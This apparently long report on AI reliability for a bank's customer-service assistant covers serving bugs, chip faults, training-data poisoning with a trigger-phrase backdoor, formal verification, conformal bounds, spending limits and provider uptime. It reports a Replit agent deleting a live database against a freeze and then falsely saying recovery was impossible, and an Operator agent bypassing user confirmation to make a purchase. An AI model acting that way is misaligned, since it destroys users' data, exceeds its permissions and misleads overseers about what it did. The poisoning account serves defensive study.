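The last fault was in the step that selects a token. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the software has to compare probabilities stored on several chips. The model computed these probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program then identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024.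 In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens could pick entirely wrong ones with some batch sizes and model configurations. Switching debugging tools on or off could also make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

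### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. In a *canary release*, a small share of users gets the new version first, so that a fault reaches few people and the operator can compare those users with everybody else. The company says its evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary change in load balancing.

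Faults that affect few requests are hard to detect, even with good evaluations. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of requests right, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests and turns half of those from right to wrong. Accuracy falls to 89.6%. The bank would have to grade about 70,000 conversations from each of the old and new versions to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the fault affected 16% of requests, accuracy would fall to 82%, and about 230 conversations on each version would be enough.

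Canary releases therefore lower the risk from large faults much more than from small ones. With enough graded conversations, they can support a statistical bound, but it applies only to conditions during the trial. The routing error started small, and more than three weeks later a different change made it larger. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. A bank could do this on a modest scale by asking its live assistant the same questions about invented customers every hour and checking the answers against known correct ones.

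If such a check fails, the quickest remedy is usually *rollback*, a return to the previous version. It doesn't require a full diagnosis. Anthropic, for example, reversed the token-selection change for Sonnet 4 without reproducing the bug on that model. But the bank has to keep the old version ready, and rollback won't recover refunds that the faulty version has already paid.

An *equivalence test* checks for the fault more directly. It runs the same input through two implementations of a model and compares the results. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google and says it holds them to strict equivalence standards. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 90 silent errors in SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. In one, vLLM limited how much earlier text every layer of Google's Gemma 3 could use, though the limit should have applied to only five of every six layers.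 The model's score on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%. Asked for the total of a sandwich order, it answered $100 instead of $29. Developers took three months to find the cause.

Ekka automates the search by comparing intermediate results, component by component, with those of a trusted implementation. Small differences are normal, so Ekka divides the suspect program's deviation by the deviation that low precision alone causes in the trusted one. Healthy components score close to 1, and the faulty ones scored between 3.1 and 1,093. In tests on 17 real faults, a single run listed the faulty component among its suspects 80% of the time, for under $30 a case. The method needs an input that triggers the fault and a correct reference implementation, which a bank renting its model through an API won't have.

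### Privacy against debugging

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company says this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The controls that protected confidentiality therefore probably made the reliability failure last longer.

The bank's conflict would be sharper, because its conversations contain balances and payments. If it opened all of them to the developer's engineers, it would disclose customers' records to people with no right to see them. It could instead ask a customer who reports a bad answer for permission to share that conversation, and investigate everything else with invented accounts. Similarly, Anthropic plans to develop better tools for investigating reported conversations without weakening privacy. Some faults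 will take longer to find this way, especially those that customers don't notice. That delay seems acceptable for a bank, provided it can roll back a suspect change before it understands the fault.

### When only the product changes

Anthropic had a second decline in quality, which led to several weeks of complaints. Its April 2026 report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, not to servers. Companies that used the models through the API were unaffected.

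On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers. On 26 March, to save computation, it began deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. The deletion was meant to happen once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a length limit to the system prompt, including a maximum of 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the limit after four days.

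The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. When the company later gave the faulty code to its models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. The company now plans to have more staff use the public version of the product and to run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality will also go out gradually, after a *soak period* in which they run under observation.

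A bank that buys through an API can *pin* its model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of the newest one. It should also fix the versions of its own system prompt and tool settings, since an instruction to be brief can change the assistant's work as much as a new model can. Pinning prevents planned changes to the weights for as long as the developer keeps offering that version as promised. Pinning would not have helped in August 2025, when the servers degraded the answers of models whose version names had stayed the same.

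Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the bugs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and called a month's wait for an explanation "crummy". InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had really deleted old reasoning to cut costs, and another who found it deceptive to change the system prompt without telling users. It also describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files, which showed that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first.

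Anthropic replied that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full, and that it never intentionally degrades its models. The dates and fixes it published support the first claim. But Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, giving up some quality for speed and lower usage, and announced the change in a notice in the product. Users who noticed a decline were right. Kennedy's 47% and Anthropic's 3% don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic's figure covers only the length limit.

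### Chips that compute wrongly

Software checks generally assume that chips do arithmetic correctly. Occasionally a chip produces a wrong result with no error signal, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices and warns that a single faulty device used for inference can give wrong results to thousands of users.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, monitored training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). The monitoring slowed training by 0.86%. The incident rate was one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. At that rate, a bank with eight GPUs would wait 28 years on average for an incident. But all the errors came from permanent defects and recurred on the same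 devices, so a bank that owned a faulty GPU would see errors more often than this average suggests. The study didn't measure inference, where rates may differ.

These defects are hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Most incidents set off none of the usual alarms, such as those for infinite or invalid numbers.

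Factory tests don't solve the problem either. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that only 25% of the defects had shown up before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year later. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Lei and colleagues report a higher detection rate, about 70%, for NVIDIA's diagnostic tool. Error-correcting memory did not detect the faults because they were in the arithmetic circuits.

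The method that worked was to replay the exact job on the suspect GPU and a healthy one and compare the results bit for bit. This requires repeatable computation, which changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% at ByteDance. The overhead is larger in customer service, where batch sizes change all the time. A provider could still replay a small random sample of live requests on a second machine, alongside regular hardware tests. Meta's slowest test covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and a faster one takes days. These measures lower the risk but don't put an upper limit on it, and a bank that rents its model has to rely on the provider to carry them out.

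### Poisoned training data

Somebody can also change a model's behaviour on purpose, by poisoning its training data before the bank tests it. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

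Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained each combination three times. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

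In *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. This finding is more relevant to a bank, because customers write part of the training data if the bank fine-tunes its assistant on past emails.

Researchers chose gibberish, a crude effect, because it is easy to measure. The models were also small by current standards. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text in a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. The study doesn't show that any commercial model has a backdoor, but it suggests that developers can't rely on a large volume of training data for protection.

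Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, and reading samples of the data helps little. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set held about 155 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents. It is more useful to record *data provenance*, which covers where each document came from, when it was collected and who could have edited it. The developer can then exclude doubtful sources or trace a bad document later. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a website's owner can add poisoned text even when the site's history is fully documented.

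### What a signature proves

An attacker can tamper with a model by swapping the finished model file, without touching the training data. *Model signing* protects against this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for it. For every file in the model, software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check both the list and the files.

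Anyone who steals the private key could sign a false model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to reduce this risk, in which the signer gets a short-lived certificate tied to an identity and every signature goes into a log. A company that monitors the log can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

A valid signature proves that the files are exactly those the key holder signed. This assurance is mathematical in the cryptographic sense, and it depends on the key being safe and the algorithms sound. It doesn't prove that the model is accurate or that its training data were clean. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on 250 poisoned documents and signs it, the signature will still be valid. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details of the training data to the format, but signing those details would prove only who supplied them.

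A bank that runs an open model on its own servers can check the model files' signature each time it loads them. If it uses a model through an API, it never receives the files and must trust the developer to run the right ones. Even when the right files are running, the servers can degrade the output, as Anthropic's did in August 2025.

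## Can correct behaviour be proved, or errors stopped before they do harm?

A valid signature proves which model a server has loaded, but a bank would also like proof of how the model behaves. Researchers can prove some things about a network's behaviour, mostly about how it responds to small changes in its input. They usually test image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A bank that lets customers photograph their cheques would want to know that nobody can get a rejected cheque accepted this way.

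### Proof by adding noise

*Randomised smoothing* can provide this assurance for a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take an existing classifier, run it on many copies of a picture with random noise added, and use the category that comes out most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the most common category comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

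R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With two categories the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the bank's classifier rejects 90% of the noisy copies of a forged cheque, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The smoothed classifier would still reject the cheque if the forger changed one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by 16 levels each.

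The proof uses the worst classifier that fits the 90% figure. Changing the picture shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. The worst classifier's boundary between the categories is a flat plane at right angles to the shift, because then the copies cross it fastest. After a shift of length d, this classifier rejects a share Φ(1.28 − d/σ) of the copies, which is above one half when d is less than 1.28σ. Every other classifier that starts at 90% rejects at least that share, so the proof doesn't depend on what is inside the network.

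Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from samples. The assurance therefore combines a proof with a statistical bound. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius increases only to 1.91.

Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of test images correctly and proved those classifications stable against changes of up to 0.5. For changes of up to 3.0, the figure was 12%. This required heavier noise, which cut accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%.

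The method is hard to apply to a bank's assistant. A program can add 0.1 to the brightness of a pixel but not to the word "refund", and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of noise as "ill-defined" for tokens. Researchers have tried other random changes, such as blanking out words, but *CluCERT* (2025), which offers a more efficient variant, says large-scale certification takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. At 10,000 samples for each of 2,000 conversations, the bank would have to run its model 20 million times a day. Even a method that needed little computation would have trouble with meaning, because "please refund this" and "please don't refund this" differ by one word but the assistant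 ought to treat them differently.

### Checking a network directly

*Neural-network verification* analyses the network itself instead of sampling its answers. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have, and calculates layer by layer which values the network can produce. The ranges it calculates are often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a program that treats the two terms of x − x separately gives a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Splitting the inputs into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 narrows the range to −0.5 to 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. The best tools combine such splitting, called *branch and bound*, with tighter ways of calculating the ranges. They either prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

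*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest annual competition, in which 13 verification tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it.

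Today's language models are harder to verify because of their design, called the *transformer*, as well as their size. The competition's vision transformers had only about 70,000 weights, and their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this problem set contains almost no false properties, so it is a poor test of whether a tool's proofs are sound.

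Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported result in the main track, and the winner gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its numbers, so a proof that holds by a tiny margin may fail on a chip. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

Smoothing and verification usually prove that an answer stays the same under small changes to the input, not that it is right. If a classifier takes a forged cheque for a genuine one, either method may prove that it makes the same mistake for every nearly identical picture. The proof also doesn't cover cheques that look unlike the tested ones. Verifiers can prove more when engineers can write the correct behaviour as a rule about a few numbers. In one set of competition problems, networks read five measurements and advise aircraft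 how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools settled all 186 properties in that set.

A language model cannot be checked on every possible input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 messages of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only observes a model's answers would, in the worst case, need a number of queries proportional to that total. Proofs become practical only for sets of inputs with a structure that a verifier can exploit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal methods still work only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights.

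Verification tools can already check small language filters. Two of the competition's networks, with about 4,000 weights each, classify sentences, for instance to recognise when somebody asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier checks whether the network gives the right class everywhere in a box that contains various rewordings of the sentence. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not match any real sentence. A bank could use a filter like this to send fraud reports straight to staff, but the proof would not cover the model that produces the 30 numbers or rewordings that fall outside the box.

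### Quantitative guarantees for whole systems

A more ambitious proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which require three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
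- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a verifier would need more accurate data about starting conditions than any software could realistically get. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what one group of proposals would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

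*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats these two as the most substantive. One reply is that they attack a stronger claim than the approach needs. Martinez Suñe, commenting on Dickson's essay, points out that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Another advocate, commenting under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. On this view, it doesn't matter much that nobody can verify arbitrary existing software.

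The first reply addresses the complaint about certainty but not the one about the world model, because a proof that some harm has a probability below one in a million is only as reliable as the model used to calculate that probability. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* still called it "risible" to claim that anybody could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, but thought monitoring systems while they run was an excellent idea.

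Whether correct behaviour can be proved depends on the task. A bank can describe its ledger exactly because the ledger consists of numbers and rules that the bank wrote, so "no customer receives more than £100 a month in refunds" is a complete specification. The bank has no comparable description of how customers understand an explanation of overdraft terms, so it can't prove that its AI assistant never misleads them.

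Work since 2024 has helped more with the proofs than with the specifications. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded projects in this area. Verification tools have also become easier to write. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition with no wrong results, is "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote it from plain-language instructions. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies formal analysis to guardrail classifiers, the filters that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, and describes earlier safety claims for them as "fundamentally heuristic". None of this work defines mathematically what counts as misleading a customer.

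### Knowing when not to answer

When nobody can define a correct answer mathematically, staff can still label past answers as right or wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses such labels to put a statistical bound on errors in new answers, whatever model produces them. Suppose the assistant sorts disputed charges into five types, each with its own refund rule, and gives each type a probability. Staff have labelled 999 past disputes with the correct type.

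1. For each past dispute, the bank calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the correct type. A high score means that the assistant was far off.
2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th, because 95% of 999 + 1 is 950. Say this score is 0.88.
3. For a new dispute, the assistant keeps every type with a probability of at least 0.12, which is 1 − 0.88.
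4. If exactly one type remains, the assistant applies its refund rule. Otherwise it *abstains* and passes the case to staff.

If the new dispute resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of landing in the first 950. The method's *coverage guarantee* is therefore that the remaining types include the correct one in at least 95% of disputes.

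The 95% is an average over all disputes, including those that go to staff. If the assistant handles 60% of disputes alone and all the misses are among them, it applies the wrong rule in 8.3% of those disputes.

The bank can instead apply the method to wrong replies. It collects 199 draft replies that staff have marked as wrong, sorts them from lowest to highest by the assistant's confidence and takes the confidence of the 190th, say 0.97. The assistant then sends only replies with a confidence above 0.97. On average, at most 5% of wrong drafts will get through. If 4% of drafts are wrong, 2,000 conversations a day produce 80 wrong drafts, of which at most four reach customers on average.

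Four a day is still far more than one serious failure in 39,000 conversations. To reach that rate, the assistant could let through only one in every 1,560 wrong drafts. The bank would need at least 1,559 labelled wrong drafts to set such a threshold, and would have to check about 39,000 conversations to collect them. A direct test takes about 117,000 conversations, but it gives 95% confidence, while the conformal bound holds only on average.

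The bound holds even if the assistant's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, but the assistant is then much less useful. If it is about equally confident when right and when wrong, a threshold that stops 95% of its wrong replies will also stop nearly the same share of its right ones, and staff will have to answer almost everything.

The ranking argument also assumes that old and new cases are as if shuffled together, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. A new fee or a new model breaks this assumption, and Pan and colleagues warn that dependence between successive cases in live data also breaks it. The bank can label fresh cases every week and reset the threshold. This helps with gradual change, but not against an attacker who looks for emails that make the assistant both confident and wrong.

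### Limits outside the model

Ordinary code around the model can stop some errors whatever the model does. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of "an untrusted service account". The restrictions should be separate checks that the agent can't waive.

Besides the £50 limit on each refund, the bank might cap refunds at £100 per customer per month and £2,000 a day in total. An engineer can then prove that the assistant never pays out more than £2,000 a day. Unlike a statistical bound, this guarantee also holds against attackers, provided every payment goes through the check and the check works when the system is busy. Suppose a customer has £40 left of the monthly £100 and two refunds of £40 arrive at the same moment. If both checks read the remaining amount before either records its payment, both refunds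 go out. To prevent this, the program has to check the remaining amount and record the payment in one indivisible step.

The caps also have a drawback, because an attacker who triggers £2,000 of false refunds by nine in the morning blocks everyone else's refunds until the next day.

Fixed rules can also restrict what the assistant writes. A program can insert balances, fees and deadlines from the bank's database and block any reply that contains other figures. The figures are then as accurate as the database, although the sentence around them can still mislead.

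*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task requires. For each conversation, the bank could give the assistant a credential that opens only the logged-in customer's account, so the database rejects requests for any other account. This limits what the assistant can read, but the bank needs further rules for where the assistant may send that information.

The bank can require a person to confirm larger refunds. The payment system has to enforce this, because an agent may skip a step that depends on its cooperation. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on people's behalf, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. A payment system that required a code from the user's phone would have stopped the purchase.

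People also approve things out of habit. If a clerk has to confirm 500 refunds a day and spots only half of the ten that are wrong, the other five go out with the clerk's approval. If the clerk had to confirm only the 50 largest, they could spend ten times as long on each. Confirmation lowers the risk, but the bank has to measure by how much.

Reversible actions, such as refunds held for a day, leave time to correct mistakes. But the bank can't make a stranger forget another customer's records, and a customer who relied on a wrong deadline may already have missed the real one. Actions like these have to be checked before they happen.

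The *Simplex architecture* combines several of these ideas. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s for physical control systems. A complex controller does the normal work while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module switches control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

The handover has to happen early enough to prevent the assistant from exceeding a limit between checks. Suppose total refunds must not exceed £2,000 a day, the decision module checks the total once a minute, and the assistant can issue at most ten £50 refunds a minute. The module must hand control to the bank's simple controller as soon as the total passes £1,500, because the assistant could refund another £500 before the next check. The simple controller might be a menu that displays balances and queues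 refund requests for staff.

A proof for such a system would cover the spending limit but not how well the assistant serves customers before the handover. The proof also depends on the decision module being able to measure the danger. The module can easily track total refunds, but it is hard to measure whether a customer is about to act on a misleading explanation, so the module would have no clear moment to step in.

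### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software for its users, deleted a live database "despite instructions forbidding it", as Rabanser and colleagues note. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those used in development.

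| Measure | Likely effect in this case | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to change anything | None: it was in force, and the agent ignored it | Lower risk |
| Access only to a test copy | The agent could not have touched the live data | Proof, if the access controls work correctly |
| Limit on records deleted per command | Blocks a mass deletion, but not many small ones | Proof for each command |
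| Confirmation enforced by the database | The user could have refused | Lower risk |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | Recovery, perhaps without the latest changes | Lower risk |

Restricting the agent to a test copy would have been the surest protection, and it would hardly have hindered the work, since an agent building software rarely needs to delete live records. A bank's assistant only has to read accounts and request refunds, so its credentials shouldn't permit deletion. Proofs of stability against small changes to the input would not have helped at Replit, because nobody had tampered with the input.

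The agent's false statement about recovery could have made the damage permanent if Lemkin had believed it. After a failure, staff should check the database itself instead of asking the agent.

### Several checkers, one mistake

A bank can also ask several checkers whether a refund is allowed and follow the majority. If three checkers each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

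3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes are wrong 10% of the time, exactly like a single copy.

Real checkers fall somewhere between making independent errors and making identical ones. Suppose three checkers each have a total error rate of 10%. All three are wrong on a particular 5% of requests, and their errors on the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as with full independence. Neither adding more checkers of the same kind nor requiring them all to agree can bring this below 5%.

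Using models from different developers helps keep a service running when one provider fails. It also makes the models' errors less alike, though less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

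Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the set of 71 models, a shared developer raised agreement by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five points. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model becomes less likely to disagree with the remaining mistakes.

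Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also cluster on them. The 60% figure also doesn't show how often two models are wrong on the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested answered the same 160 questions wrongly, out of about 12,000. If each model had independently erred on half the questions, the chance of even one such question would have been less than one in ten million. Some of the 160 may have errors in the answer key, and some are hard, but hard questions are where a bank would want its checkers to differ.

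Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given, and underrates more accurate ones. A bank that uses a model to grade its assistant should therefore compare a sample of the model's grades with grades given by staff.

Later work also suggests that models' errors are correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of 67 frontier models that describes a "co-failure ceiling" on the benefits of voting, and another in which nine model judges amounted to "two effective votes". By the usual formula for effective sample size, nine votes are worth two when the average correlation between them is about 0.44. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model often fail together, so engineers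 can't multiply their separate failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail at once.

Checkers are more useful together when they work in different ways. A short program can compare a refund with the fee table while a model reads the conversation and a clerk reviews unusual cases. These checkers share fewer sources of error, although all three would pass a wrong refund if the fee table were wrong. The bank can test them together on 1,000 past refunds it knows were wrong. If each checker misses 10% of them and the misses are independent, about one refund should get past all three. If 30 do, the checkers share a weakness, and staff can look for it in those 30 cases.

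## How often are AI services unavailable, and why?

Spending limits and separate checkers can stop a wrong refund, but they are no help to a customer when the model behind the assistant doesn't respond at all. Providers publish their availability as *uptime*, which each of them computes by its own rules, usually over the past 90 days. Since 90 days have 2,160 hours,

hours lost = 2,160 × (1 − uptime)

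An uptime of 99.4% therefore means about 13 hours without service, and 99.99% means about 13 minutes.

### The published figures

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82% uptime over 90 days for claude.ai, its chat site, which is more than 25 hours of downtime. By early September its uptime had risen to 99.4%, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which also gives 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs. In late November OpenAI reported 99.97% for the APIs but 99.26% for ChatGPT.

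| 90 days up to | claude.ai | Claude API | ChatGPT | OpenAI APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | – | – | 99.91% (1.9 h) | 99.99% (0.2 h) |
| Late April 2026 | – | 99.05% (20.5 h) | – | – |
| 10 June 2026 | 98.82% (25.5 h) | 99.17% (17.9 h) | – | – |
| 4 September 2026 | 99.4% (13.0 h) | 99.5% (10.8 h) | 99.64% (7.8 h) | 99.94% (1.3 h) |
| Late November 2026 | – | – | 99.26% (16.0 h) | 99.97% (0.6 h) |

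The API columns matter most to a bank because its assistant reaches the model through the API. The April figure for the Claude API comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), which calls it substandard for business use. The three biggest cloud providers averaged about 99.97% uptime in 2024, or two and a half hours of downtime, according to Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*.

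Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) uses the incidents that companies chose to publish to estimate the availability of AI companies and older online services from October 2025 to February 2026. It estimates about 99.99% for the payments company Stripe and about 99.76% for OpenAI, and concludes that AI services are much less reliable. However, OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its own APIs from December to March, the same as the estimate for Stripe. The conclusion is better supported for Anthropic, which reported between 99.05% and 99.5% for its API from April to September.

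Total downtime also doesn't show how the lost hours are spread. Anthropic logged incidents on eight of the first nine days of June. Across the roughly 215 services that Nordic APIs covers, half of all incidents ended within about 90 minutes, but a network failure at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, lasted 50 hours. Bank staff could probably take over from the assistant for 90 minutes, but doing so for two days would be much harder.

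### What an uptime figure leaves out

OpenAI's November availability figure for ChatGPT was 99.26%, which is lower than the figure for any of its 16 components and so can't be their average. The agent feature had the lowest figure, 99.55%, and ordinary conversations had 99.95%. The components' losses add up to about 0.8% of the time, close to the overall loss of 0.74%, which suggests that OpenAI counts any period when at least one component had a fault. If so, somebody who only wanted to chat lost about an hour to faults in conversations and at most another hour and a half to faults in logging in, compared with the 16 hours implied by the overall figure.

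The published figure can overstate availability for other customers. OpenAI warns that its figure combines all models, subscription levels and types of error, so individual customers may see something different. When several Claude models failed on 5 June, Opus 4.6 was back after 17 minutes and Opus 4.5 after 2 hours and 21 minutes. A bank whose assistant ran only on Opus 4.5 would have been without it for about eight times as long as a bank that used Opus 4.6.

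Providers can count partial outages in different ways. If 30% of requests fail for an hour, a provider could reasonably record 60 minutes of downtime, or 18, or none because most requests succeeded. Time of day also matters, because a bank loses far more conversations in an hour-long outage at noon on payday than in one at three in the morning.

Slow answers may not count as downtime. If a reply takes a minute, the request has succeeded, but the customer may have given up. Providers can also easily leave out refusals under a *rate limit*, a cap on how many requests each customer may send in a given time. They see the limit as working as designed, even though the bank's customers get an error message. A service that answers promptly but badly, as Anthropic's did in August 2025, loses no uptime either.

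Status pages can also be late. According to Anthropic (2026), trouble with its Claude services began at 20:00 UTC on 14 August, but the company did not post its first notice of the incident until 23:57, 14 minutes before the trouble ended. Earlier the same day, a faulty security certificate had made the status page hard to reach for about three hours. Operators who wait for an official notice before switching to a backup may lose most of the backup's benefit.

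Independent trackers don't settle the matter, because they have counting rules of their own:

- canivibe's *Is Claude (Anthropic) down?* covers only the Claude API and Claude Code. On 24 August it showed 98.15%, which is 40 lost hours. Two days later Anthropic's figures for the two came to 25 hours, even if they were never down at the same time. The tracker takes its data from official status feeds, so it presumably gives partial outages more weight.
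- APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* (2026) showed 85.33% on 23 October, or 317 lost hours. One fault in the web console for developers lasted more than six days. If the tracker counted it in full, it accounts for almost half the total, and a bank that only calls the API might never have noticed it.
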